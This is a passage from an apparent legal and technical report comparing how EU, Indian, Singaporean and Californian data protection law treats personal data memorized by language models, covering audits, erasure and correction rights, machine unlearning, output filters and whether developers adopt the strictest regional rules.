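Google also tested the model on about a million training passages and detected no memorization. This result alone does not rule out memorization. If a random sample of m passages contains no memorized ones, the true share is below about 3/m with 95% confidence, which is 3 in a million for a sample of this size. Google's training data contain about 13 billion sequences, so the model could have memorized nearly 40,000 of them without the test finding any. The mathematical guarantee is therefore better evidence, even with its limits.

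The protection reduces the model's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without differential privacy. *VaultGemma* reports that the model is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company using a model to sort invoices might accept this, but one selling a general chatbot probably would not.

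### One audit for several laws

An audit needs a reference list of the facts or passages that testers look for in the model's outputs. It needs a different list for each law, because a memorized sentence that matters under one law may be irrelevant under another.

| Law | What to search for | What the list must record | Result that would help the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anything about an identifiable person in the training data, with sensitive data counted separately | Source page and type of data | An insignificant chance for every person, or a legal ground for keeping the weights |
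| DPDP Act, from May 2027 | Personal data that neither the person nor a legal duty made public | Who published each page, and why | No such data, or valid consent for them |
| PDPA | Mainly data that were not publicly available, such as customers' chats | Whether the page was open when collected | No non-public data used without consent or an exception, and reasonable protection |
| California | Data outside the state's definition of publicly available information | Why the business believed the data were public | Only publicly available data, or compliance with consumers' rights |

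A developer can test the model once and then sort the findings by law if its reference list records where each item came from. For example, if the model outputs that the person in Pune takes insulin, the developer can treat the finding as exempt only if its records show that it trained on the original post alone.

The experiments suggest how to design the tests. Auditors should include a comparison group of similar people who were not in the training data, so that they can subtract lucky guesses. They should also look for paraphrases, discount answers that the question already contains, and switch off web search. If outsiders can download the weights, the auditors should test the model without its output filter.

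A random sample is good for estimating an average, but the GDPR's test concerns every person in the data. To rule out a one-in-100-million rate with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to test about 300 million people and find no memorized data. A more practical audit combines a random sample with a search where memorization is most likely: passages that appear many times, long passages, and pages used late in training. Canaries, which are invented facts planted in the training data, can show how these factors affect a particular model. If the model memorizes canaries planted ten times but not those planted once, the auditor knows to concentrate on people whose details appear on many pages.

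No regulator has set a pass mark for these audits. The EDPB's 2024 opinion leaves authorities to judge from the developer's documentation, and its 2026 draft adds that a developer should keep records of its tests after anonymisation is complete. A finding of no personal data is worth little without details of the test, so a convincing file would state how many people the auditors tested, how they chose them, how many queries they assumed and what they found for each type of data.

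### Which laws require an audit

None of the laws compared here explicitly requires developers to test a model for memorized data. Several require something close to it.

| Law | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Regular testing of security measures (Article 32); an impact assessment for high-risk processing (Article 35) | In force |
| DPDP Act | A yearly audit and impact assessment, for significant data fiduciaries only | From May 2027 |
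| PDPA | No general duty to audit; reasonable security arrangements | In force |
| California | Yearly cybersecurity audits for larger businesses | Rules in force; first reports due from April 2028 |
| China | Regular compliance audits, at least every two years for companies with data on more than 10 million people | In force |

If weights contain personal data, the GDPR's duty to test security measures arguably extends to tests for extraction, because a leak through the model is a failure of confidentiality. Article 35 requires an impact assessment when a company uses sensitive data on a large scale, which probably includes training on a web crawl. The assessment must describe the risks and the measures against them, but the developer chooses how to measure the risks. Otherwise, EU law encourages testing more than it requires it. A developer needs test results to prove that its model is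 anonymous, but it doesn't have to prove this if it accepts that the model contains personal data. The Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would require developers that rely on the exemption for leftover sensitive data to carry out regular, documented checks.

India will have the most explicit duty to audit, though only for companies that the government designates. The auditor must report significant findings to the Data Protection Board. The Rules do not mention memorization, but an auditor could hardly assess a chatbot's risks without checking for it. In Singapore, a voluntary audit mainly helps a developer show that its security was reasonable if the model later leaks personal data.

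### Whether the audit is lawful

Auditing a model uses personal data, since the tester needs to know what the person in Lyon wrote in order to check whether the model repeats it. Under the GDPR, this use requires a legal ground and, for health data, an exception to the ban on processing it. The EDPB's draft says that a company anonymising data can presumably rely on the ground and exception it had for its earlier use of the data, if the anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. The same reasoning should cover tests of whether the anonymisation worked. A developer that had no valid exception when it collected the stranger's copy cannot rely on this reasoning, because it has no exception to carry over.

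The developer also has to keep the reference list, perhaps for longer than it would otherwise have kept the pages. It could store coded fingerprints of passages instead of the text and compare the model's outputs with them. This reduces the harm if the list leaks, but the fingerprints are useful only because they can be matched to text about real people, so they are probably still personal data for the developer. They also detect only exact copies.

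Outside researchers need their own justification for using personal data. Nolte and colleagues note that academics often decide for themselves which data to use and how, so a researcher may personally be a controller. In their experiment on GPT-J, they chose a fact about a US president to avoid exposing a lesser-known person. That is sensible, but tests on famous people can't show whether a model has memorized data about private individuals. EU law has special provisions for research, although the research exception for sensitive data depends on EU or national legislation that sets safeguards.

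The medical study provides an example of such safeguards. Stanford's ethics board approved it and waived patients' consent, the notes never left a secure computing environment, and Ronaghi and colleagues published no real patient text. Subramani and colleagues checked the contact details in their study themselves because sending them to outside workers would have exposed them further, which limited how many items they could test. Large audits will face the same trade-off between reliable results and the number of people who see the data.

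India's Act requires some companies to hire an auditor but does not give the auditor a separate ground for using personal data. A court is unlikely to rule a compulsory audit unlawful, and the auditor can usually act as the company's processor. Independent researchers could use the Act's exemption for research and statistics, as long as they follow the prescribed standards and do not use the data to make decisions about particular people.

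In Singapore, a tester also has to consider the re-identification offence in section 48F of the PDPA, described earlier. It applies to individuals, so an employee of an audit firm could be personally liable. If the model's output includes a person's name and illness, the tester probably hasn't re-identified anyone. The risk is clearer if the developer replaced names with "Person 1" before training and the tester matches an output to the original post.

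The Act provides several defences, which the accused must prove. One applies if information about the person's identity is publicly available, which would help a tester who matched an output to an open web page. Another covers acts that a law or court order permits or requires. A third protects someone who reasonably believed they were testing how well an organisation had anonymised its data, as long as they notified the organisation or the regulator as soon as practicable. Auditors hired by the developer can avoid needing a defence by getting written authorisation that covers re-identification. Independent researchers without permission would have to report a successful match promptly to use the testing defence.

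## Erasure, correction and machine unlearning

If an audit shows that a model discloses to strangers that someone takes insulin, that person will usually want the developer to delete the information, or to correct it if it is wrong. Of the EU, Indian, Singaporean and Californian laws, only the GDPR gives people a right to erasure that clearly covers pages a company scraped without their involvement.

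### What people can demand

| Law | Erasure | Correction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 16, 17 and 21 | On listed grounds, however the company got the data | Inaccurate or incomplete data | In force |
| DPDP Act, section 12 | Only data the person agreed to share or volunteered | Same limit | From May 2027 |
| PDPA, sections 16, 22 and 25 | No general right, but people can withdraw consent and companies may not keep data without a purpose | Errors and omissions | In force |
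| California, sections 1798.105 and 1798.106 | Only data the business collected from the person | Inaccurate data the business holds | In force |

Article 17 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which a person can have data erased, and two of them suit scraped data. One is that the company used the data unlawfully, for instance by using health data when no exception allowed it. The other is that the person has objected under Article 21 and the company has no overriding reason to continue. A developer would struggle to show that a general chatbot needs to know about a private person's illness. It would have a better argument about a head of government's illness, because Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of expression and information.

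The developer has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. After erasing or correcting data, it must also tell everyone who received that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the model's weights contain personal data, those recipients may include every company that has a copy of the model.

India's right to erasure covers only data "for the processing of which she has previously given consent", according to the text on India Code, including data that the person volunteered for a stated purpose. Oddly, this means that people cannot have their data erased if a company took it without asking.

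Section 8(7) of the Indian Act separately requires companies to erase data once the "specified purpose" is over. This does not close the gap, because the Act defines that purpose as the one in the company's notice to the person, and a scraper gives no notice. The person can still use the company's grievance procedure and then complain to the Data Protection Board that the company had no legal ground for using the data. The Board can impose a penalty and issue directions, which could presumably include an order to delete the data, but the person has no right to such an order.

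People who did consent, for example by letting a chatbot company train on their conversations, would do better to withdraw their consent than to ask for erasure alone. A company may refuse an erasure request under section 12 if it still needs the data for the purpose the person agreed to, and it could argue that this purpose is running the model. That argument fails once the person withdraws consent, because section 8(7) then requires erasure unless another law obliges the company to keep the data. Withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, but if the weights contain the person's data, continuing to run the model would be a further use without consent.

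In 2024, a member of parliament in Singapore asked what people could do without a right to erasure. The minister answered that organisations must stop keeping personal data once they have no business or legal purpose for it, whether or not the person ever consented (Ministry of Communications and Information, *Provision for Deletion of Personal Data upon Request*, 2024). The regulator can order an organisation to destroy data it should no longer have.

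This limit covers scraped data, but it depends on the organisation's purposes, and a developer that keeps its training set for the next model still has one. In its July 2026 guidelines, the regulator tells such developers to publish their reasons for keeping the data longer and to review regularly whether they still need it, as Rajah & Tann Asia reports. Withdrawing consent does not help people whose posts a developer scraped under the exception for publicly available data, because the developer never relied on their consent.

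Singapore's right to correction is broader. An organisation must correct an error unless it has reasonable grounds to refuse. If it doesn't make the correction, it must annotate the data with the change the person asked for, according to LawPlayer's copy of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (2012). Model weights, unlike a customer database, have no place for such a note.

The Act also exempts "derived" personal data from correction, as ASIFMA, a financial industry association, points out in its *Response to Public Consultation* (2026). A developer might argue that whatever its model produces about a person is derived data. That argument would be weak for an illness the model invented, because the exemption covers data that an organisation derives from other personal data, and the model may have had no such data to work from.

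California's right to deletion covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer, so it would not cover most scraped pages even if the state did not exclude publicly available information. Under a separate law, the Delete Act, residents can send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, who had to begin acting on these requests in August 2026. A company that sells training data about people it has no relationship with could be a data broker, but the Delete Act also excludes publicly available information.

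None of these laws mentions machine unlearning. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models mentions it only as one of the safeguards that can help a developer pass the balancing test. According to DSCI, Singapore's June 2026 draft named unlearning as an emerging technique that companies should follow and adopt. Law firms' summaries of the final guidelines refer more generally to technical measures for removing inaccurate data.

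### Singapore's advice when correction is impractical

The Singapore guidelines give the most practical advice so far on what to do when a developer cannot readily correct a model. They acknowledge that training sets are vast and that a model does not store data in a traditional repository. Stephenson Harwood reports that these difficulties do not relieve organisations of their duties, but that the regulator expects only what is reasonable in the circumstances.

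According to Rahmat Lim, developers should check accuracy, remove duplicates and record where data came from before training. They should also consider each request individually and grant it where reasonable, for example if the data are in a database that the chatbot searches for its answers. The guidelines encourage them to remove the data from the training set before the next training run and to adopt better removal techniques as these mature. In the meantime, they can use output filters.

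The searchable database is a useful example because chatbots sometimes store information about a person outside their weights. KC and colleagues distinguish memorization from the memory feature in many chatbots, which saves what a user has told them for use in later conversations. A company can find and delete an entry in this memory like any other record, but it cannot do the same with information in the weights.

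ASIFMA wanted more certainty and asked the regulator to treat a company as compliant if it had acted in good faith, excluded the incorrect data from future training and taken other measures, such as output safeguards, where deletion was not yet feasible. The final guidelines recommend much of this, but the law firms' summaries don't mention any guarantee that a company taking these steps will be treated as compliant. The guidelines are advisory, though Rajah & Tann Asia expects them to play a key role in deciding whether a company has breached the Act.

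ASIFMA also raised a problem that the guidelines do not really solve. Suppose a bank in Singapore runs a chatbot on another company's model, and the model states a customer's occupation incorrectly. The customer has a right to correction from the bank, but only someone who can change the weights can correct the model. If the developer only processes data on the bank's behalf, the Act does not oblige it to handle the request. The bank therefore needs a contract that requires the developer to help.

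### Retraining in full or in shards

Fully retraining a model without a page is the surest way to remove that page's influence from the weights, but no developer could do this for every request. Nolte and colleagues write that full retraining is often not possible, since the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars.

Developers regularly train new models, so they can leave a page out of the next training set with little extra work. But the old model still reflects the page and stays in use until the developer withdraws it, and copies that others have downloaded stay in use for longer. The developer also has to avoid training the new model on the old one's answers, which could carry over information from the page.

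In a 2021 paper, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the training set into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a page, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, a single deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

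The saving disappears as requests accumulate. If 100 deletions fall at random among 20 shards, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is (19/20)^100, or about 0.6%. The expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × [1 − (19/20)^100] ≈ 19.9.

| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

Handling the 100 requests one at a time would take more work, because retraining a shard 100 times is equivalent to five full retrainings. The developer can save copies of each model during training and restart from the last copy made before training reached the deleted page. This helps with a single deletion, but with five deletions in a shard, the earliest comes on average a sixth of the way through, so the developer still has to repeat about five-sixths of the training.

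Even one person's request can affect several shards. The original Lyon post and the stranger's copy would have a 95% chance of being in different shards. Developers can reduce the number of shards affected by grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, such as users' conversations, into a few shards. They cannot do this for scraped pages without knowing who will make a request.

Sharding suits small classifiers better than chatbots. Each of the 20 models would learn from only 5% of the text and would be much weaker than one trained on all of it. The company would also have to run all 20 for every answer.

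### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead of building a new one. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. The program increases the model's loss on the text it should forget. If it does only this, the model soon gets worse at everything else. Most methods therefore also train on text the model should keep, for example by minimising

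−(loss on text to forget) + λ × (loss on text to keep),

where a larger λ gives more importance to the model's other abilities.

TOFU, one of two 2024 benchmarks that shaped how researchers test these methods, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the full set, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them from other training data.

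MUSE uses real text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, to test whether an unlearned model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference can still show that the text was in its training data. It also measures how well the model performs on other tasks and whether the unlearning method can handle large or repeated removal requests. MUSE tested eight unlearning methods. Most could stop the model from reciting the text, but they generally damaged its other abilities and worked poorly when requests were repeated.

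The membership test shows that unlearning can go too far. A model that was never trained on a passage can still predict some of it. If unlearning makes the passage far less likely than it would be under such a model, the gap reveals that someone asked for its removal. For a person who wants to hide an illness, this may be nearly as bad as the original disclosure.

Further training can bring back information that a model was supposed to have unlearned. Deeb and Roger (2024) imagined an attacker who had some of the unlearned facts. They trained the model on those facts and then tested it on others, which nobody could have deduced from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, the model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. The information had evidently stayed in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

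The same study suggests that TOFU may be too easy a test. Its models learn about the invented authors in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger found signs that facts learned this way are harder to recover after unlearning than facts learned in pretraining, which is when a model would learn from a scraped post about insulin.

### When compression restores what a model forgot

Companies often compress a model before using it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run, but it can also undo unlearning.

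*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. Unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, while quantization rounds the weights to a limited set of values. If weights range from −0.1 to 0.1, the distance between neighbouring values is

0.2 / 2⁴ = 0.0125 with 4 bits, and 0.2 / 2⁸ ≈ 0.0008 with 8 bits.

If unlearning moves a weight by 0.001, the change survives compression to 8 bits, but at 4 bits the old and new weights usually round to the same value, which undoes the unlearning for that weight. A weight close to the boundary between two values can still cross it, as about 8% of the weights in this example would. *QUAIL* therefore slightly overstates the effect in saying that any change smaller than the step between values disappears.

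In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after compression to 4 bits.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found the same weakness in newer tests. They applied seven unlearning methods to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed the tests before compression. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. Khan and Sohel want tests on the 4-bit version to become standard. This makes sense for developers that publish weights, because they cannot control how others compress them.

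Researchers have begun to design unlearning methods that withstand compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failures to forgetting that depends on very precise weight values, so small changes undo it. Its method searches for weight values at which the forgetting lasts despite small shifts, and it performed substantially better on the MUSE benchmark.

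*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives figures for another method, on scales where lower numbers mean better forgetting.

| MUSE test | Before compression | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| News: recites the text | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News: answers questions about it | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books: recites the text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Books: answers questions about it | 30.90 | 25.48 |

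Recitation stayed rare, but the model's score on questions about the news articles rose by almost half. A developer that reported only the recitation scores would miss that increase.

The most relevant result for data protection is more encouraging. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the removal of private information about people, rather than general facts, and found that compressing the model brought little of it back. Private facts may therefore be easier to remove reliably than the knowledge that most benchmarks test. But further training could also bring them back, so a developer would still need to check for that.

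### Facts stated on other pages

A person who asks for erasure usually wants information removed from the model, whereas most of these methods remove a particular text. In the original MUSE experiments, retraining a model from scratch without the news articles removed them completely, yet the model still scored about 33 on questions about them, compared with about 64 for the model trained on them. Some of the retrained model's answers were lucky or partly right, and others came from text that covered the same events.

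The same applies to the insulin posts. If the developer removes the original Lyon post and retrains, the model can still learn the fact from the stranger's copy. If it removes both, the model may infer the illness from another post where the same person complains about an insulin pump. A developer that receives a request therefore has to search its data for the fact and for other descriptions of the person, not just for the address the person supplied. Different people can share a name, so the person may have to provide more details about themselves for this search.

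Erasure by the developer also leaves both pages online, so a chatbot with web search can still open them. To stop this, the person would have to ask the two websites to take the pages down or ask the search service not to return them.

Correction is harder than erasure because the model must produce the right answer as well as stop producing the wrong one. Editing the weights may only partly work, as in Nolte and colleagues' experiment with the US president's name. If the false statement was never in the training data, there is nothing to remove, and a retrained model may still generate a similar one.

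### Whether an output filter is enough

Output filters are technically the weakest option but the easiest to use. A filter can start working within hours, costs little and does not affect the model's other abilities. It is also the only one of the four methods that works equally well on statements the model has invented.

The legal case for filters is that most of the harm is gone if no user can get the information from the service. Search engines already satisfy erasure requests in a similar way, by removing a link but not the page. Nolte and colleagues argue that the right to erasure extends to a model's weights, but they accept that some providers may be able to filter answers instead of removing data points. Output safeguards would also be enough in some cases under the proposed Digital Omnibus exemption for leftover sensitive data.

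The case against filters rests first on the wording of Article 17, which requires the controller to erase the data and has no exception for cost in its basic duty. The omission seems deliberate, because under the same article a controller that has published the data must consider available technology and cost when it informs other controllers. The Omnibus exemption concerns the ban on using sensitive data and would not amend Article 17. The search-engine comparison is also imperfect, because Google stops linking to pages that belong to someone else, while the developer holds the weights itself.

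Filters also fail in practice. If a model always reveals the illness when someone asks, and a filter stops 99% of such answers, 10 out of every 1,000 people who ask will still learn it. A user may get past the filter by asking for the answer in another language or in code. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run the model without the filter.

A filter can also block too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of the US law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood. Such a filter affects everyone with the same name and blocks accurate information along with false claims.

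The arguments against filters are stronger where the weights are public or the developer never had the right to use the data. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, a reasonable authority might accept a tested filter as a temporary measure, if the developer also deletes the pages from its stored data and leaves them out of the next model. The authority should set a date for retiring the current model. No EU court has approved this compromise, and Article 17 gives a complainant a good argument against it.

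| Method | GDPR | DPDP Act, from May 2027 | PDPA | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or shard retraining | Satisfies the right if the developer also deletes its copies and the old weights | Same, where the right applies | More than the guidelines expect | Satisfies the right, where it applies |
| Approximate unlearning | Depends on test results | No guidance | To be adopted as it matures | Listed as an option in the legislature's analysis of AB 1008 |
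| Output filter | Disputed | No guidance, but the Act says "erase" | Accepted in the interim for inaccurate data | Listed as an option in the same analysis |

### The complaints against OpenAI

Most of the European disputes have concerned false statements. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block answers about the person only by suppressing other information about them as well. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to the Irish authority in September 2024, because OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for European users.

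noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for such questions and no longer repeated the accusation. noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

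Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. The Norwegian case would be a good test because it separates correction from erasure. The accusation probably did not come from any document, so OpenAI could not comply by deleting one. If the weights never contained the accusation, the web search that replaced the invented answer may be a better remedy than any form of unlearning. OpenAI would still have to show that the model does not make the claim when search is off.

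In 2023, before letting ChatGPT return to Italy, the country's data protection authority required OpenAI to give people, including those who had never used the service, a way to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a form for erasure requests and said it could not yet correct such errors. The authority accepted this at the time and did not require OpenAI to retrain the model.

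In December 2024, the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal ground and for failing to inform people. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign on people's rights to object to the use of their data and to have it corrected or erased. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The authority could now appeal only on points of law, to Italy's highest civil court. The best-known European penalty for training a chatbot therefore does little to help anyone who wants to force a developer to change a model.

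### Orders to delete whole models

US regulators have gone further in one respect by making companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has obtained several such orders, usually through settlements.

| Company | Year | What it did | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Used customers' photos to develop facial recognition after misleading them about the feature | The models and algorithms it developed with the photos |
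| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from the data |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and algorithms derived from them |

In January 2025, South Korea's regulator similarly ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model built with data about Kakao Pay users who had not consented.

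These orders punish companies for how they obtained or used data. They do not give individuals a right to have a model deleted, and none concerned a general language model. Destroying a facial recognition system built on one app's photos affects one company, whereas destroying a leading chatbot over some unlawfully scraped pages would affect all its users. An EU authority would have to justify destroying the chatbot as proportionate. It is more likely to order the developer to clean its data and replace the model by a deadline. Deletion orders matter most to small, specialised models, such as one a hospital trained on records it had no right to use.

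### Requests from Lyon, Pune and Singapore

Suppose that in June 2027 each of the three people asks the US developer to remove the information that they take insulin. The developer is subject to all three laws, and its model outputs this information whenever someone asks about one of these people by name.

The person in Lyon has the strongest claim. They can object because strangers are learning about their illness, and the developer has no convincing reason to keep the information. The developer must delete both the original page and the copy from its stored data, even if the person knew only about the original. It should block the answer immediately and leave both pages out of its next model. If the person also insists on removing the fact from the current weights, the developer can try approximate unlearning and test the result, including after further training and compression. No EU court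 has decided whether it must do so.

The person in Pune has no right to erasure for either page. The original post is outside the Act because they published it themselves. The copy is probably covered, but the right to erasure doesn't apply because they never consented to the developer's use of it. They can complain to the Board that the developer lacked a legal ground for using the copy. Even if the Board ordered the developer to delete the copy and retrain the model, the developer could lawfully use the original post to train it on the same fact.

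The person in Singapore cannot demand erasure, and they cannot withdraw consent because they never gave it. They have nothing to correct as long as they take insulin. If they have stopped, they can ask the developer to correct the outdated statement. The developer should then consider removing both pages from its training set before the next run and filtering the answer until it has a better way to change the model. If they had told the developer's chatbot about the insulin in a private conversation, and the developer had trained on it with their consent, they could withdraw that consent. The developer would then have to stop using the conversation and delete it once it had no business or legal reason to keep it.

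## Whether developers follow the strictest law, the loosest, or make regional versions

The US developer owes the person in Lyon much more than it owes the people in Pune and Singapore. It could still treat all three alike by deleting all six pages and blocking the answer everywhere, because neither Indian nor Singaporean law stops a company from doing more than it must. If developers generally did this, the GDPR would in practice protect people far outside Europe. Developers could instead train wherever the rules are loosest, or give people in each country only the protections that country's law requires.

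### The Brussels effect and its rivals

In a 2012 article, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to change how companies behave worldwide without a treaty. Companies follow EU rules to sell in Europe, then apply the same rules elsewhere because one product costs less than two. Other governments may later copy the rules, partly because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs. Bradford expects companies to adopt the strictest rule worldwide only if five conditions hold.

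| Condition | For a chatbot developer and the GDPR |
|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to abandon | Usually holds, since the EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Holds for companies with European customers, much less for others, such as Clearview |
| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Mostly holds |
| The rules attach to something that can't move | Holds, since a developer can move its servers but not its European users |
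| The company can't cheaply make separate versions | Depends on the stage of training |

The third condition mostly holds, but not fully, because no law is the strictest on every point. Indian law probably requires consent for the stranger's copy of the Pune post, while the GDPR might allow a similar page under legitimate interest. A developer that wanted one data set acceptable everywhere would have to leave out more than any single law requires.

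*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published in 2019) predicted that the GDPR would influence the use of personal data worldwide and favour companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that don't. Meta has the same advantage in AI over companies that scrape other people's websites.

An older theory predicts the opposite of the Brussels effect. If companies can choose where to operate, governments may compete for them by loosening their rules, as US states are often said to have done with company law. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI systems, describes a related response called "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Companies may also make different versions for different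 markets.

Microsoft and Facebook both sold in Europe and could each choose whether to give users elsewhere GDPR rights, and they chose differently. In 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. The same year, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its US parent, which took them out of the GDPR's reach.

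The best statistical evidence for a Brussels effect in privacy concerns websites. Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 of them for 18 months around the GDPR's start date. Websites, including those the GDPR did not bind, reduced their connections to outside technology providers such as advertising and analytics firms. This suggests that EU law can have effects abroad even where regional versions are possible. But dropping a tracking tool costs a website much less than retraining a model costs an AI developer, so the result may not apply to AI.

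### What developers can separate by country

Developers can separate their own users' data by country fairly easily, because each account is usually linked to a country. When Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, it said that it had not trained the underlying models on EU users' data. The separation is imperfect, because the GDPR protects the person the data describe, who may not be the account holder. If someone in Chicago posts about a friend in Lyon who takes insulin, a filter based on the account's country won't remove the post.

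Scraped pages are much harder to separate by region. A developer can exclude pages with French web addresses, but both of the Lyon pages could have other addresses, and software that guesses where people live makes too many mistakes to remove everyone in a region from the data.

A developer can't remove Europeans' data by deleting part of a model's weights, because no separate part holds it. A version without that data would require a second training run, or unlearning on a scale that nobody has shown to work. Fine-tuning a regional version takes much less compute, but it mainly changes how the model answers and may not remove what it memorized.

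A developer can still license the same weights differently by region. In September 2024, Meta published Llama 3.2, a family of publicly downloadable models, but its licence for the versions that handle images excluded individuals and companies based in the EU. European consumers could still use products that contained those versions. Because the file was the same everywhere, the exclusion limited who was allowed to run the models but did not protect the people whose data was used to train them.

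Outputs are the easiest part to vary by country. A company can switch off a feature or filter an answer according to the user's account or internet address. Users can get around this with a VPN, a service that makes them appear to be in another country. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were increasingly using VPNs to reach tools that companies had withheld from them, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora.

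A regional filter also fails to protect people in the region from users elsewhere. If the developer blocks the answer about the person in Lyon only for users in the EU, a recruiter in Chicago can still learn about the insulin. In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, 2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide, although a national authority may order this after weighing the interests involved. A chatbot developer could argue that its legal duty to filter answers is also limited to users in the EU. That argument does not extend to memorized data in the weights, which the developer holds wherever its users are.

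### What each approach might cost

The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns €1 billion a year before training costs, €300 million of it in the EU. A training run costs €100 million. Cleaning the data to the strictest EU standard costs €10 million and makes the model slightly worse, which lowers earnings by 2% wherever the developer offers it. Filtering the model's answers in the EU instead costs €5 million, but leaves a 10% risk of an EU fine or order that would cost the developer €200 million. Strict cleaning removes that risk.

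| Approach | Calculation (€ million) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One strict model worldwide | 10 + 2% × 1,000 | 30 |
| A strict model for the EU and an ordinary one elsewhere | 100 + 10 + 2% × 300 | 116 |
| One ordinary model with EU filters | 5 + 10% × 200 | 25 |
| Leaving the EU | Lost earnings | 300 |

The developer would choose filters, but only by a small cost margin. If the risk of enforcement rose above 12.5%, the strict model would be cheaper, and people in Pune and Singapore would benefit from European enforcement. If the developer earned only €20 million from the EU, leaving that market would be cheapest.

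A second model makes sense only if strict training does serious damage to quality. Suppose that it lowers earnings by a share q instead of 2%. Two models then cost less than one strict model if

110 + 300q < 10 + 1,000q,

which means that q must exceed one-seventh, or about 14%. Ordinary data cleaning probably costs far less than that. Differential privacy might not, since *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) warns that it can cause two-digit drops in accuracy when the privacy guarantee is meaningful. An EU rule that effectively required differential privacy would therefore be less likely to spread abroad than one that required better filtering.

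The calculation treats the law as a financial cost, as Bradford's theory largely does. It shows which approach a company might find cheapest, but that approach may be unlawful.

### What companies changed, and where

Most of the changes that regulators obtained applied only in their own region.

| Company | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2023 | Let users keep new chats out of training | Worldwide |
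| OpenAI, April 2023 | Let non-users object to training on their data | Europe |
| Google, June–July 2023 | Delayed its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, after questions from the Irish regulator | EU |
| Meta, June 2024–May 2025 | Paused training on public posts, then resumed with an objection form | EU; the UK pause ended earlier |
| X, August 2024 | Stopped using certain public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok | EU and EEA |
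| LinkedIn, September 2024 | Held back from training on members' data | EEA, Switzerland and, after a regulator's questions, the UK |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Began asking consumers to allow training on their chats, with the setting on by default | Announced without regional exceptions |

Meta is the clearest example of a developer varying its practice by region, because it had the same kind of data about people everywhere but offered an opt-out where a regulator had demanded one. In June 2024, after the Irish regulator intervened, Meta "paused plans to use public data on its platforms" for AI training in Europe, but it kept training on posts from elsewhere. That September, a Meta executive confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company used adults' public posts from Australia and did not offer Australians the opt-out available to Europeans. Meta began offering Brazilians a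 right to object after their regulator ordered it to stop training on their posts.

OpenAI applied part of its response to the Italian order of 2023 worldwide. The setting for chats was software that it could give to everyone at almost no extra cost. Handling objections from people who don't use ChatGPT takes more work, since someone has to check who is asking and what the model produces about them, and OpenAI offered that option only where the law required it.

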